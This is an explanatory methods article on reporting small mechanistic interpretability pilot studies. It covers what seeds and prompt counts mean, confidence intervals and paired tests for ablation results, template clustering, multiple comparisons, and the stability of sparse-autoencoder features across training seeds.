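# Reporting Small Pilot Studies in Mechanistic Interpretability: Seeds, Prompts, Uncertainty and the Wording of Claims

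## What a small interpretability pilot is, and what "one seed" and "few prompts" mean

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Much of it concerns language models, networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one main approach as reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into components, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test them. If a hypothesis fails its test, they revise the breakdown or the hypotheses.

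An interpretability project often starts with a pilot study, a small study to find out whether an effect or method deserves a larger test. A pilot may use one model, one random seed and a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, the input texts on which the researcher observes the model. "Seed" and "number of prompts" can each mean several things, and the strength of a pilot's evidence depends on which meanings its report uses.

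### The basic methods

One small task can illustrate the standard methods. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, handles indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and Wang and colleagues measured success as the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 such sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher score 99.3% of the time.

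Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see how the output changes. A researcher might switch off one attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in the text, and check whether "Mary" still outscores "John". The crudest version sets the activity to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's activity with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference sentences kept the grammar of the originals but used three unrelated names, so the average preserved where a name appeared but not which name it was. An ablation that changes little does not prove that the component was inactive. When the team ablated all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit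 difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another and measures the change in output. Usually the behaviour occurs on one prompt, called clean, and not on the other, called corrupted. For IOI, the corrupted prompt could end "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher copies one head's activity from the clean run into the corrupted run and looks for a shift back towards "Mary". Copying in the opposite direction instead tests whether the behaviour breaks when the clean run loses that activity, so a report has to give the direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, advises that the two prompts should differ in a controlled way and that patching is strongest when combined with ablation, held-out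 prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, some steer attention away from "John", and some copy "Mary" to the output. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled or overwritten. With only the 26 heads intact, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which the team reported as 87% of the full model's performance.

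Other researchers compute faithfulness differently. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the chosen measure of behaviour, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. Subtracting m(∅) takes away whatever score remains when no circuit is running. Suppose that a fully ablated model still had a logit difference of 1.0. A circuit with 3.10 against a full model's 3.56 would then score 2.10/2.56, or 82%, where the plain ratio gives 87%. A percentage without its formula is hard to compare with anything.

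A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, applied a publicly released SAE to layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For each token, the SAE turns the 768 numbers that represent the model's state into a short list of active features out of 24,576. On IOI sentences, one of those features was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". The study is a good example of a small pilot because it used one model, one SAE, one layer and 300 prompts, and ran entirely on a laptop.

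### What a seed fixes

Software makes "random" choices with a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. An interpretability project can use such a generator at several points, and changing the seed means something different at each.

| Seed | What changes with it | What the spread over several seeds measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed of the model | Starting weights and the make-up or order of training batches | Dependence on one particular training run |
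| Training seed of a tool, such as an SAE | The tool's starting weights and the order of its training data | Dependence on one copy of the tool, with the model unchanged |
| Sampling seed | Which prompts the researcher draws, or which tokens the model generates | Dependence on one draw of prompts or outputs |
| Seed of a random control | Which randomly chosen components serve as the comparison | How typical one random comparison is |

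The clearest example of a training seed comes from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. They kept the code, data and settings of the original runs and changed the seeds for the starting weights and for the composition of the training batches. Each size now has ten versions that differ only by chance.

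The "five random seeds" in Moghadasi and Ghaderi are sampling seeds. Each one draws a new set of 300 IOI prompts, while GPT-2 small and the SAE stay the same. The check was still informative, because it showed that the model failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts in every draw, but that the originally reported SAE feature was the one most strongly associated with failure in only one of the five draws. A reader might take "five seeds" to mean five trained models or five trained SAEs, but the study used only one of each.

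A single paper can use "seed" in more than one way. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which looks for signs of correctness inside eleven language models, three seeds control how the data are split into training and test sets and how the models generate text. Its causal experiments all use seed 42 and rely on a large held-out sample (617 items in the steering experiments) rather than on several seeds. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which compares ablating selected attention heads with ablating random ones, the seed determines which random heads are chosen. The paper at first reported one random choice per condition. Eight further choices showed that the original value was typical for OLMo 1B, where the results had a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points. For Pythia 1B, the result depended mainly on which random heads were chosen.

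Changing the seed sometimes has no effect on the result. A forward pass, which computes a model's next-token scores from its input, normally has no random step. Sampling a token from those scores is random, but greedy decoding avoids this by always taking the highest-scoring token. If a pilot patches one head on fifty fixed prompts and finds an average effect of 1.84, rerunning it with seeds 0 to 4 will give 1.84 each time, with a standard deviation of zero. That zero is not evidence that the effect is robust, because all five runs repeat the same computation on the same prompts.

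Reruns sometimes differ in the last digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to changes in batch size, the number of inputs processed together. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. A different graphics processor or software version can do the same. On a hosted service, batch size depends on other users' traffic. Recording these differences helps anyone who wants to reproduce the numbers, but they don't measure how stable a finding is.

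*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports its main results over three seeds, with 26.61 ± 0.00 for one dataset and 62.76 ± 1.86 for another. The paper explains that the forward pass is deterministic and that the seed changes only the slice of validation data used for calibration. So "± 0.00" means that the three slices led to the same calibration setting. Without this explanation, a reader could easily mistake it for stability across training runs.

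Results can vary more between training seeds than the error bars in papers usually suggest. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first compared training recipes using one run of each. It then repeated a single recipe with new seeds, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data, while keeping the benchmark fixed and decoding greedily. The results spread about twice as widely as suggested by the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test items.

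### One released model is one model instance

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance as a particular architecture with particular initial parameters, trained on a particular dataset. By that definition, GPT-2 small is one instance. The 100,000 sentences of Wang and colleagues give a precise estimate of what this instance does on such sentences. More prompts would reduce the uncertainty about this instance, but not about other instances of the same architecture.

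Whether this is a weakness depends on the claim. A researcher describing GPT-2 small needs only GPT-2 small. Trott argues, though, that the field mostly aims at general claims about language models, and those need several instances. Even then, a finding may generalise only in some respects. In the Pythia models, heads that attend to the preceding token formed at about the same point in training whatever the seed, but not reliably in the same place in the network. Adding a few other released models helps less than it seems to, because GPT-2, Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and training data as well as in seed, so if a result changes from one to the next, nobody can tell which difference was responsible.

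### What "n prompts" counts

Researchers usually make IOI prompts from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for names, places and objects. Wang and colleagues made 100,000 examples from 15 templates, or about 6,700 per template. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 from 43 templates and split the templates among four sets of 10,000, so each set has about eleven templates if the split was even. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 300 prompts, with four templates and eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 "keys" prompts and 19 of the other 255. This is strong evidence about the word "keys" in those four templates, but it provides only one example for the claim that ambiguous nouns in general disturb the model.

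In patching, each measurement needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one, so fifty pairs involve a hundred texts but yield fifty measured effects. In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, every IOI sentence comes with eight altered versions. The eight comparisons share the same original, so they are not independent observations. The choice of altered version also affects what the experiment measures. If the altered version replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures the preference for the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

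A mechanism for solving a task is hard to find on prompts where the model fails, and Mueller and colleagues advise that a model should generally perform a task well before anyone analyses how it does so. Some researchers therefore drop the failed prompts before the analysis, and how many they drop depends on the scoring rule. GPT-2 small scores 0.92 on the benchmark's IOI test set when the right name must be its top choice among all tokens, and 0.99 when the right name need only beat the other name. Researchers starting with 10,000 prompts would drop about 800 under the stricter rule and about 100 under the looser one. The 79.7% accuracy in Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who required an exact match, cannot be compared directly with the 99.3% in Wang and colleagues, because the scoring differs in the same way.

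A pilot might generate 200 prompts from four templates, drop 30 that the model gets wrong, and pair each of the rest with a corrupted version. The paper could truthfully report "n = 200", "n = 170" or "n = 340", but the prompts would still use only four sentence patterns. If each template supplied 50 prompts and all 30 failures came from one template, that template would have 20 prompts left and the others 50 each. Readers could see this imbalance only if the paper reported the full set of counts, including those for each template.

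### Why researchers run pilots, and what they can settle

The most obvious reason for using one seed is that retraining a model takes much more computation than analyzing it. The main analysis of Moghadasi and Ghaderi took about twenty minutes on a laptop, and each follow-up check took under ten. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares four variants of a language model, calls retraining them all at every scale with several seeds "computationally prohibitive" and instead trains each variant three times at one small setting. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for the same reason. For most released models, the public has only one training run and no way to obtain another.

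Small models are the exception. Besides the Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues list 25 versions of BERT, an older language model, and ten training runs of GPT-2 at two sizes, one of them the size of GPT-2 small. A researcher who picks a pilot model from these sets can test a finding on a second training seed by downloading another model.

A pilot's results are mostly exploratory. In exploratory work, the researcher looks through the data for patterns and then settles on a hypothesis. In confirmatory work, the researcher chooses the hypothesis, the measure and the criterion for success first, then collects new data to test the hypothesis. The same number is weaker evidence in exploratory work, because a search through enough components will turn up something impressive by luck. Wang and colleagues' brief look at the larger GPT-2 medium is exploratory, and they call it preliminary. They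 found that a few heads again affected the output directly, but not all of them behaved like those in GPT-2 small.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi moved partway from exploratory to confirmatory work. They found the effect of the word "keys" while analysing results from prompts that were not designed to test it. During the same analysis, they picked one SAE feature from 24,576 candidates because it had the largest difference between failures and successes. They first thought this feature caused the failures, in which case ablating it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy on the 45 "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a net loss of one prompt, so the simple causal explanation failed. The behavioural effect has better support because they tested it again on four new sets of prompts, this time with a definite expectation that could have failed. Those sets used the same templates and objects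 as the original, so the confirmation extends to new combinations of familiar parts.

A stricter test would also change the parts. Mueller and colleagues provide one set of prompts for discovering circuits, another for tuning the method and two for testing. One test set is private and uses names and objects that appear in none of the public sets, so a researcher cannot adjust a circuit to fit it.

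## What a few prompts and one seed can show statistically

The pilot described here and its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A researcher takes one released language model with 144 attention heads, as many as GPT-2 small has, and writes 12 IOI-style prompts, four from each of three templates. The intact model chooses the right name on all 12, but by a narrow margin, so a small drop in the logit difference can flip its answer. The researcher ablates one target head and counts the flips, then does the same with one control head.

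| Template | Prompts | Flips, target head ablated | Flips, control head ablated | Mean drop in logit difference, target head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| All | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1.2 |

The two prompts that flip under the control ablation also flip under the target ablation. Across the 12 prompts, the drop in logit difference from ablating the target head has a standard deviation of 1.5.

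For these 12 prompts, the result has no sampling uncertainty, because ablating the target head again would flip the same nine answers. Sampling uncertainty arises when the researcher generalizes to other prompts of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a large, unseen population. Every interval for the pilot rests on the same assumption. A researcher who wrote 12 prompts by hand did not draw them at random, so the intervals are at best a guide to the uncertainty and are probably too narrow.

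### An interval for the flip rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, captures the true value 95% of the time. The most familiar version for a proportion relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of large samples roughly normal:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed proportion and n is the number of prompts. For 9 flips out of 12, the formula gives 75% ± 24.5 points, or 50.5% to 99.5%. With 10 flips the upper limit would be 104%, and with 12 the interval would have no width.

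The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It keeps every candidate rate for which 9 out of 12 lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it computes the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96:

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

The pilot's Wilson interval has a centre of 68.9% and a half-width of 22.2 points, so it runs from 47% to 91%. This interval includes 50%, while the normal interval narrowly excludes it, so the choice of formula matters to a researcher who wants to write that the head is needed on most such prompts.

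Published advice differs on which interval to use. Miller recommends the normal formula, with the standard error printed beside each score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true success rate, and counted how often each type of interval contained it. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was further from 95% in smaller samples. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals that initially treat every success rate as equally likely. For the pilot, that Bayesian interval is 46% to 91%, almost the same as Wilson's.

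The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues repeated it with other distributions and found that Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal intervals. The disagreement with Miller is also narrower than it looks, because Miller's formulas assume a large number of questions, and the guide suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. For a 12-prompt pilot, the case for Wilson intervals is strong, since they take no extra work and do no harm in large samples.

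Neither work supports bootstrapping the 12 prompts, another common habit. Resampling them can't add prompts that the researcher never wrote. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals, like those from the normal formula, were too narrow in small samples.

### Comparing the target head with the control

A flip rate of 75% would mean little if ablating any head had the same effect. The target and control heads were ablated on the same prompts, so their effects should be compared prompt by prompt. McNemar's test does this using only the discordant prompts, where one ablation flips the answer and the other does not. In the pilot, seven prompts flip only under the target ablation and none flip only under the control. The other five behave the same way under both, so they don't show which head matters more.

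If the two heads mattered equally, each discordant prompt would be a fair coin toss. The probability that all seven fall on the same side, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016

A report needs to give the discordant counts, or the result for every prompt, because the totals alone are not enough for this calculation. Suppose the control ablation had instead flipped two of the three prompts that the target ablation did not flip. The totals would still be 9 and 2, but the discordant prompts would split 9 to 2 and p would be 0.065.

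Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too conservative and recommend the mid-p version for small samples. The mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed result, which gives a p-value of 0.008 here. Either test is defensible if the researcher chose it before seeing the result.

A small p-value supports only the conclusion that, on prompts like these, ablating the target head flips more answers than ablating this particular control head. The choice of control can matter a great deal, as it did for Pythia 1B in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. With 143 other heads available and only 12 short prompts, a researcher could test many more controls.

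### When nothing fails

The intact model picked the right name on all 12 prompts. The normal formula would put its failure rate at exactly zero, with no uncertainty. A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be before 12 successes in a row became surprising. If the failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

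q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model succeeds on all 12 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 22%. A model that fails on 22% of such prompts would still succeed on all 12 about 5% of the time.

The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, which gives 25%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no events does not prove that none can occur. The exact formula is hardly more work and also allows other confidence levels. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this flexibility for preliminary data. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to 32%.

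The calculation assumes that the researcher did not filter the prompts. If they wrote 15 and dropped three that the model got wrong, the count of 0 failures out of 12 results from the filtering, and the right figure is 3 out of 15.

### The size of the effect

A count of flips discards the size of each drop in logit difference. A drop of 0.3 that just crosses zero counts the same as a drop of 4, and a large drop that stops short of zero isn't counted. Miller works out a related case in which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Rounding each probability to right or wrong triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The drop in logit difference avoids this kind of rounding, so the pilot should report it as well as the flips.

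The mean drop is 1.2 and the standard deviation, s, is 1.5. With only 12 values, s is itself uncertain, and the t distribution allows for this with a multiplier larger than 1.96. For 11 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of prompts) it is 2.20:

1.2 ± 2.20 × 1.5/√12 = 0.25 to 2.15

Miller's multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval of 0.35 to 2.05. The choice of multiplier makes little difference with 12 independent observations, but the pilot does not really have that many.

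### Twelve prompts from three templates

Four prompts that share a sentence pattern may respond to an ablation in similar ways. The mean drops of 2.3, 1.1 and 0.2 and the flip counts of 4, 3 and 2 suggest this. The intra-cluster correlation, r, measures this similarity. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters, which here are templates. Prompts from the same template are no more alike than any others when r is 0, and they respond identically when r is 1.

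With m prompts per template, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If r is 0.5, the pilot's design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so its 12 prompts are equivalent to 12/2.5 = 4.8 independent ones. Using 4.8 instead of 12 in the Wilson formula widens the interval for the flip rate from 47%–91% to about 33%–95%.

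The value 0.5 is an assumption, and the pilot provides very little evidence about whether it is right. A standard analysis of variance on the 12 drops estimates r at 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.96, so the effective sample size could be almost anything between 3 and 12.

In real data, r can be high. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. The template accounted for 74% to 84% of the variance in success, depending on the difficulty level. A test of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 when they came from 10. These figures are for success on arithmetic problems, and r for the effect of an ablation could be higher or lower.

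The simplest way to respect the clustering is to treat each template as one observation. The three template means average 1.2 and have a standard deviation of 1.05. With two degrees of freedom, the t multiplier is 4.30:

1.2 ± 4.30 × 1.05/√3 = −1.4 to 3.8

The interval now includes zero, well inside its limits. The exact paired test is also inconclusive. All three templates favour the target head over the control, but three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.25. That is the lowest value possible with three templates, and a value below 0.05 needs at least six.

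Whether the wide interval is too cautious for a head that flipped nine answers out of twelve depends on the population the claim covers. If the claim covers only new names and objects in these same three templates, the differences between templates are not a source of uncertainty, and the spread within them gives an interval of about 0.3 to 2.1. The wide interval applies to a claim about IOI sentences in general, for which templates A, B and C are three examples. Both intervals come from the same table, so the researcher has to state which claim the report makes.

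Miller also disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about clustering. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. On real language-model tests, this made the standard error up to three times larger. For the pilot's logit differences, however, Miller's formula gives an interval of 0.2 to 2.2, almost the same as the interval that ignores the templates. This is because the formula does not correct for estimating the spread from only three clusters, and uses a multiplier of 1.96 where the t distribution requires 4.30. For the flips, the clustered standard error is 11.8 points, compared with 12.5 unclustered, so following Miller's advice would narrow the interval.

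In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a hierarchical Bayesian model gave intervals with the right coverage in small samples, while simple and clustered normal intervals did not. The hierarchical model gives each template its own success rate and treats those rates as draws from a common distribution. It had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of model.

In Qiu's check on real results, ordinary 95% intervals from 10 templates of 10 problems each contained the target score only 51% of the time. Intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole templates contained it 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks taken from code repositories, the same kind of bootstrap produced intervals that never contained the target score when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because there were no other repositories to resample.

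Qiu proposes estimating r from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the template problems when the score was the average success of single attempts. But coverage with 10 templates was only 76% when the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Qiu also cautions that r is specific to a particular pairing of model and benchmark. An interpretability pilot rarely has earlier results from which to estimate r, and a first study of a new head may have only the three template means.

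### Adding prompts or adding templates

The design effect also shows that adding templates helps more than adding prompts to each template. If r is 0.5, doubling the pilot to eight prompts per template raises the effective sample size from 4.8 to 5.3, and even unlimited prompts from three templates could not raise it above 3/0.5 = 6. Doubling the number of templates, with four prompts in each, would raise it to 9.6. Twelve prompts from twelve templates would have an effective sample size of 12 and need no more computation than the original pilot.

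Even a small r can matter when each template produces many sentences. If r were 0.01, the 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues made from 15 templates would provide about as much evidence about new templates as 1,500 independent sentences. If r were 0.5, they would provide about as much as 30.

Miller gives a formula for planning the number of prompts in advance. To detect a true mean difference δ with 80% probability, using a two-sided 5% test, the researcher needs about

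n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ²

independent prompts. With s = 1.5, about 12 are enough to detect a drop of 1.2. Detecting a drop half that size takes about 50. In templates of four with r = 0.5, the number must be multiplied by 2.5, which means roughly 123 prompts and 31 templates. The pilot's main contribution to the calculation is its estimate of s. Its estimate of the effect is less useful for planning, since a researcher is more likely to follow up a pilot that happened to overshoot.

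### What one seed leaves unknown

Every prompt in the pilot went through the same trained model. If the researcher could retrain the model with other seeds and repeat the experiment on the same prompts, the variance of the average effect would be roughly

σ²(seed)/k + σ²(prompt)/n

where k is the number of training seeds and n the effective number of prompts. More prompts shrink only the second term. With one seed, the first term stays at its full size, and the data contain no information about what that size is. The usual variance formula divides by k − 1, which is zero when k is 1. Leaving the term out of an error bar amounts to assuming that all seeds would give the same result.

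Suppose the researcher does obtain several models, trained independently, and every one shows the effect. If a share q of all seeds would show it, the probability that k out of k do so is qᵏ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on q:

q = 0.05^(1/k)

This is the same reasoning as for the 12 prompts without a failure, with successes in place of failures.

| Independent training seeds, all showing the effect | Lower bound on the share of seeds that would show it | Half-width of the 95% interval for the mean effect, in standard deviations between seeds |
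|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | cannot be calculated |
| 3 | 37% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 55% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 74% | 0.7 |

One seed can show that a model with this behaviour exists, but it rules out only the possibility that fewer than 5% of seeds produce it. With three successes out of three, most seeds could still fail. Five out of five is the first result in the table that supports a claim about "most seeds". Four out of five is not enough, because its lower bound is 34%. To claim that at least 90% of seeds show the effect, a researcher would need 29 successes out of 29.

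Five draws of prompts on one model still count as k = 1, and so do ten checkpoints saved during one training run. Models fine-tuned from the same base model share all of its training, so their agreement is weak evidence of what would happen with a different base.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same effect in a retrained model. Heads with the same function do not reliably form in the same place, so the natural solution is to search each new model for a head that behaves like the original. But a search through 144 heads will usually find an apparent match even when no such head exists, so finding one in all five retrained models would not be surprising.

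### The best of 144 heads

The same problem may already affect the first model. The p-value of 0.016 is valid if the researcher chose the target head in advance, for example because an earlier paper had identified it. Suppose instead that they ablated all 144 heads on the 12 prompts and reported the one with the most flips. Even if no head mattered more than the control, at least one would reach a p-value this low about 90% of the time, assuming the tests were independent and each had a 1.6% chance of a false alarm.

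The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05/144 = 0.00035

The Bonferroni correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. The pilot's p-value of 0.016 is about 45 times too large to pass. No head could have passed, because even if the target ablation had flipped all 12 answers and the control none, p would have been 2 × (1/2)¹² = 0.00049, still above the corrected threshold. Twelve prompts are too few to search 144 heads with this test and confirm the best one on the same data.

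Selection also inflates the reported effect size, even when the effect is real. If ten heads would each flip 60% of such prompts in the long run, and their results were independent, the best of the ten would reach at least 9 flips out of 12 about 92% of the time. The researcher would then report 75% or more for a head whose true rate is 60%. The risk is greater when scores vary a lot between prompts, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found for the scores of model components in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

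The remedy is to choose the head on one set of prompts and test it on another. However wide the search, only one head is tested, so the threshold can stay at 0.05. In the invented example, the researcher fixes the target head, the control head and the measure, then writes 12 new prompts from 12 new templates. Ablating the target head flips 7 of them, and ablating the control head flips one of those 7. The discordant prompts split 6 to 0, so p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. The estimate to report is 7 out of 12, or 58%, with a Wilson interval of 32% to 81%. Pooling the two sets into 16 out of 24 would bring back the inflation caused by choosing the head on the first set.

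A test on 12 new prompts can easily miss a real effect. Significance requires at least six discordant prompts, since a 5 to 0 split gives p = 0.063. If the true share of prompts that flip only under the target ablation is 40%, and none flip only under the control, the test will reach significance about a third of the time with 12 prompts and 87% of the time with 20. A researcher with a fixed supply of templates may do better to search on a few and save the rest for the test.

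The pilot and held-out sets should not share templates. Qiu reports making a similar mistake on GSM-Symbolic, where the easier and harder templates come from the same 100 original questions. The first analysis split the templates separately at each difficulty level, so most of the original questions behind the pilot data also appeared in the held-out data. When Qiu split the data by original question instead, the main results for single attempts barely changed, but coverage for the 16-attempt score with 10 templates fell from 80% to 76%. Qiu notes that some of this drop may have come from having fewer distinct questions in the new pilot set. Holding out IOI prompts that only put new names into old templates would repeat the mistake.

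## Experiments that train again with a new seed

New templates can show whether a finding depends on the prompts, but a researcher has to train the language model or the interpretability tool again to find out whether it depends on the seed. Training another SAE takes far less compute than training another language model, so the SAE studies can use more seeds, up to 96 in one case.

### Matching the features of two SAEs

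An SAE's features come in no particular order. The feature for percent signs might be number 512 in one SAE and number 9,040 in another, so comparing two SAEs starts with working out which features correspond. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the model's activity, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds when the SAE rebuilds that activity. Researchers compare two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and about 0.7 at 45 degrees. In the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2 small, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.14, so a match of 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance.

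The simplest method pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if several features end up with the same partner. The alternative is one-to-one matching, where no two features share a partner. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. The nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2 is B1. One-to-one matching can either pair A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00, or pair A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the matching with the highest total, here the second, even for large dictionaries.

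If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, both methods find a counterpart for A1 and A2. At 0.82, nearest-neighbour matching still finds counterparts for both, but one-to-one matching finds a counterpart for only one of them. In real SAEs, the choice of method has made little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got almost the same share of matched features with both methods. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the sets of features that the two methods matched and found a Jaccard index (the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union) of 0.978.

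### How many features come back

In an early result, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that their SAE training was robust to the seed. They compared two seeds, each of which changed both the sample of training data and the starting weights.

In a more controlled test, Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They matched features once by encoder and once by decoder, and called a feature shared if both matchings gave the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. About 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

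Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a matching feature, defined as one with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in 75% of the other SAEs, but most features had matches in either nearly all of them or almost none. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). In their comparison across language models, the figures for the same layer and dictionary size are 45% and 8%, so anyone quoting these figures should say which comparison they come from.

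Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that pessimism about seeds has gone too far. They propose a score that averages the cosine over all matched pairs:

score = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder directions of the i-th matched pair and n is the number of features. On Pythia 160M, their best type of SAE scored about 0.80 over three seeds.

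| Study | Model | SAE seeds | Features per SAE | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 9 | 32,768 | Same counterpart by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% shared by two seeds |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 2 | about 131,000 | As above | 30% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 96 | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
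| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 3 | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine of matched pairs | about 0.80 |

The 42% and the 75% both estimate the share of features that two seeds have in common, but Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree, and their SAEs were twice as large. Both differences would lower their figure, as they found that overlap falls when the dictionary grows. The 0.80 is an average cosine and does not mean that 80% of the features returned. The average would be 0.80 if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, but also if three quarters of the pairs had 0.98 and the rest 0.26. Song and colleagues tried many training settings and kept the ones with the highest score, so 0.80 is what is possible with tuning. A released SAE downloaded for a pilot may not have been tuned for consistency.

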